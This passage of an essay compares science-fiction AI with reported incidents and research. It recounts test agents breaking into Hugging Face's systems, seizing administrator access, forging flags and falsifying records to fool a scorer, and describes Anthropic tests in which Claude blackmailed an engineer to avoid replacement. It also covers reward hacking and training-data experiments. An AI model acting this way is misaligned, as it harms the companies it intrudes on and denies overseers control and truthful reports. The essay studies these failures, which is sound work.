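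As in the stories, human decisions helped make the break-in possible. OpenAI had tested the models without the safeguards it uses for its customers. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also had programs that check models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

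In films, officials usually notice the machine at once and overreact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a slower and more ordinary failure, similar to the problem the committee faces in Forster's "The Machine Stops". One team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in late May. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not grasp what that meant, so they repaired the damaged system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had built a new board.

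In the terms used earlier, the agents had access to Hugging Face's systems and, on some servers, authority, since the machines carried out their commands. This intrusion did not amount to control of infrastructure. The agents kept their access and authority only until someone stopped them, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI, which had also lost control of administrator access to one of its research clusters, began ending the test runs on 19 July and locked away the main model involved. Neither company's systems run a power grid or a missile force, and the agents showed no sign of trying to govern anything.

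The case shows that some of the abilities needed for a takeover now exist and that a company can overlook their use for weeks. It does not show that a takeover is likely. The safeguards were reduced, the test pushed agents towards extreme persistence, and a single incident gives no rate from which to estimate the next. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Both descriptions could be true even if the agents had no wish to rule.

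### Did anyone need to ask about consciousness?

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test contributed. None of the questions is about consciousness, and OpenAI makes no claim about it in its account. The investigators could explain the attack from the agents' notes and actions, much as Russell's imaginary reader predicts a program's behavior from its code.

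The agents did produce some of the signs that film-makers use. On finding the board, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! We've found other agents!" Wijk and colleagues describe this as an expression of great excitement. That description is fair because they could observe only the expression. A model trained on human writing would probably produce the same words whether or not it felt anything.

There is better evidence of self-awareness, which does not require experience. One agent chose a pseudonym so that others would not confuse it with an earlier agent that had the same task. Agents also kept track of whether they had already seen a forged flag, because they expected the scorer to count it against them later. Self-awareness helped the agents cooperate and plan their cheating. Neither METR nor OpenAI says that the trouble began when the agents became self-aware, and they could have been self-aware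 in thousands of harmless runs.

### What the films added to the news

By September, the attack had prompted an NPR discussion in which Nadworny and colleagues asked what stories about killer AI reveal about a confusing moment. Detrow drew a simple lesson from the *Terminator* films: "If you give too much power to AI, it will seize control". He was warning about the power people hand over, but the clip that follows is the line about self-awareness, so listeners heard the two explanations together with no distinction between them.

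Brumfiel chose HAL and Ava because both behave in ways their makers did not intend. He accurately summarized the attack, saying that the agents had a task and came up with breaking in themselves as a way to do it. HAL is probably the quickest way for a listener unfamiliar with sandboxes to understand that a machine can do harm while pursuing its assignment.

Brumfiel's comparison with *Ex Machina* is less helpful. The ending disturbs him because the audience has no idea what Ava was thinking. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than Caleb ever gets. Brumfiel is right that people do not understand how these systems work, since a model's notes may not fully reflect what produces its behaviour. But the agents left a long record of what they were trying to do, and most of it concerned a scorer.

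Detrow went further and suggested that agents were starting to think about seizing power and pushing other species aside, as Agent Smith says humans have done in *The Matrix*. The published findings describe nothing so ambitious. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

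*WarGames*, which nobody in the discussion mentioned, fits better than any of the films they chose. Its computer also does something dangerous for the sake of a score. The main difference makes the real machines look worse, because the film's computer cannot tell a game from a war, while several of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were attacking a real company and carried on.

The films also encourage people to look for one villain. Most of the agents were copies of the same model, yet some led the attack, some refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data, so "the AI" is a poor name for the group.

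### How a story could become an instruction

Film comparisons treat fiction as a way to describe AI. Fiction is also part of what AI learns from.

A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts, and how stories tend to go. If most passages in which a computer learns it will be shut down go on to describe it resisting, resistance becomes a likely continuation.

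Developers then use *post-training* to teach the model to answer as a helpful assistant. The assistant is also a character, and the model still produces its words by continuing a text. In a situation that post-training did not cover, the model may make the assistant behave as machines usually do in similar situations in its training text, so the assistant could express fear, as HAL does, without feeling any.

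In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell offers role-playing as one reason models misbehave in tests. She asks whether they feel threatened or are playing a role, and then asks, "In terms of the outcome on us, what's the difference?", much as the computer in *WarGames* does.

Tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail became famous in 2025. Fortune (2025) describes how Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. A month later, Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported similar results for models from several developers.

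This setting has a secret, a threat and a deadline, so it resembles a thriller much more than ordinary office work. That was partly deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers. A model may also recognise a scenario designed to impress human readers as the opening of a story.

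### Experiments on what models read

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the explanation Anthropic published in May 2026, considers three possible causes of the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged it, some other part of the training might have done so, or the training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. The paper favours the third explanation. At the time, nearly all the training in good behaviour consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model was acting alone with access to email.

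In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character, and that other machine characters behaved worse.

The researchers also trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them written to match the blackmail test. Training on such stories together with a large collection of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut the rates of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

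Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. The press made this sound more certain. Leistner (2026) put fiction in the headline of *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company blaming something broader, "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which includes news reports, forum arguments and research papers as well as novels.

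None of these experiments removed science fiction from a model's training data, so they show that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the misbehaviour. The most efficient remedy was training on a small set of conversations in which a person, rather than a machine, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This cut average misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

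*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct experiment, which changed the training text from the start. The researchers trained four versions of a fairly small model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Each version then answered thousands of questions by choosing between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown.

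| What the model read | Harmful choices in situations the added documents covered | Harmful choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly matters, but the experiment gives stronger evidence that good examples improve a model's behaviour than that bad examples worsen it. A model that picked at random would make the harmful choice half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent indicate little preference either way. The documents about bad behaviour also had no effect in situations they did not cover.

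After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. But the model given extra bad examples also behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so removing stories like *The Terminator* from the training data would not necessarily make a model safer. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

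The same researchers also tested fiction separately. They rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright stories to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast machine companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these did much less good than the documents about AI facing difficult choices. Anthropic had better results with stories, possibly because its stories explained the AI's decisions, while the AI in the rewritten classics was often a minor character.

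Human characters can also influence AI models. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were given further training on 6,000 stories about human beings, the assistant picked up the characters' preferences, including some it could only have inferred from body language. In one experiment, it adopted harmful behaviour that appeared when a particular cue was present. Characters who resembled the assistant influenced it more. If the same is true of machine characters, which the study did not test, HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet, because HAL is a polite computer that answers questions and so is much more like an assistant.

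All these experiments tested what models did or chose. None required the model to believe it was HAL, or to experience anything.

### Rewards and other explanations

Stories are a weaker explanation for the Hugging Face attack than for the blackmail. After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. A model may then learn to get the reward without doing the task as intended, which is called *reward hacking*. In OpenAI's example, an old boat-racing program kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

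If rewards are responsible, misbehaviour should increase as this training continues, and OpenAI found that it did. Attempts to look for hidden files and probe the limits of the test system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and the training then reinforced them. Unapproved communication between agents also rose, which OpenAI attributes to training that allowed agents to work together. Pretraining had finished by then, so the text used in it cannot alone explain the rise, though it may have supplied habits that the rewards strengthened. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", words common in science fiction, but engineers also use "swarm" for a group of agents.

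Kutasov and colleagues, however, see reason to doubt that rewards caused the blackmail. When Anthropic gave a smaller model further reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, its conduct improved, and it kept the benefits of the documents it had been trained on earlier. But the researchers used only a selection of their training tasks, and they say that good documents would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

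A model might also resist shutdown for the reason Omohundro gave, as a means to its goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so" and decided to use the affair as leverage. Omohundro's argument has been on the internet since 2008, so it is hard to tell whether the model worked this out or remembered it. Researchers could test a model in a setting that resembles no known story, once with the same goal and once without it. If it resisted only when it had the goal, planning would be a better explanation than memory.

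*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) takes another explanation from fiction itself. Its title uses Clarke's invented name for HAL's breakdown under contradictory orders. The paper argues that developers create a similar conflict by rewarding models both for complying with users and for being suspicious of them. It uses HAL to describe what may go wrong in training, so a model could have the problem without ever having read about HAL. If this explanation is right, misbehaviour should be worst where the two lessons conflict and should decrease when developers make them consistent.

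Tice and colleagues removed novels and films about hostile machines together with research papers and news, so they did not isolate the effect of fiction. To do that, researchers would need to remove only the fiction for one model and only the papers and news for another.

Mitchell's question has an easy answer for a company whose servers an agent has broken into, because the damage is the same whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters a good deal to the engineers, who would have to change different things depending on which is right. Anthropic now writes stories about admirable machines. OpenAI is expanding the programs that reward its models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining and reinforcement learning among the stages where the company plans to improve its models' behaviour.
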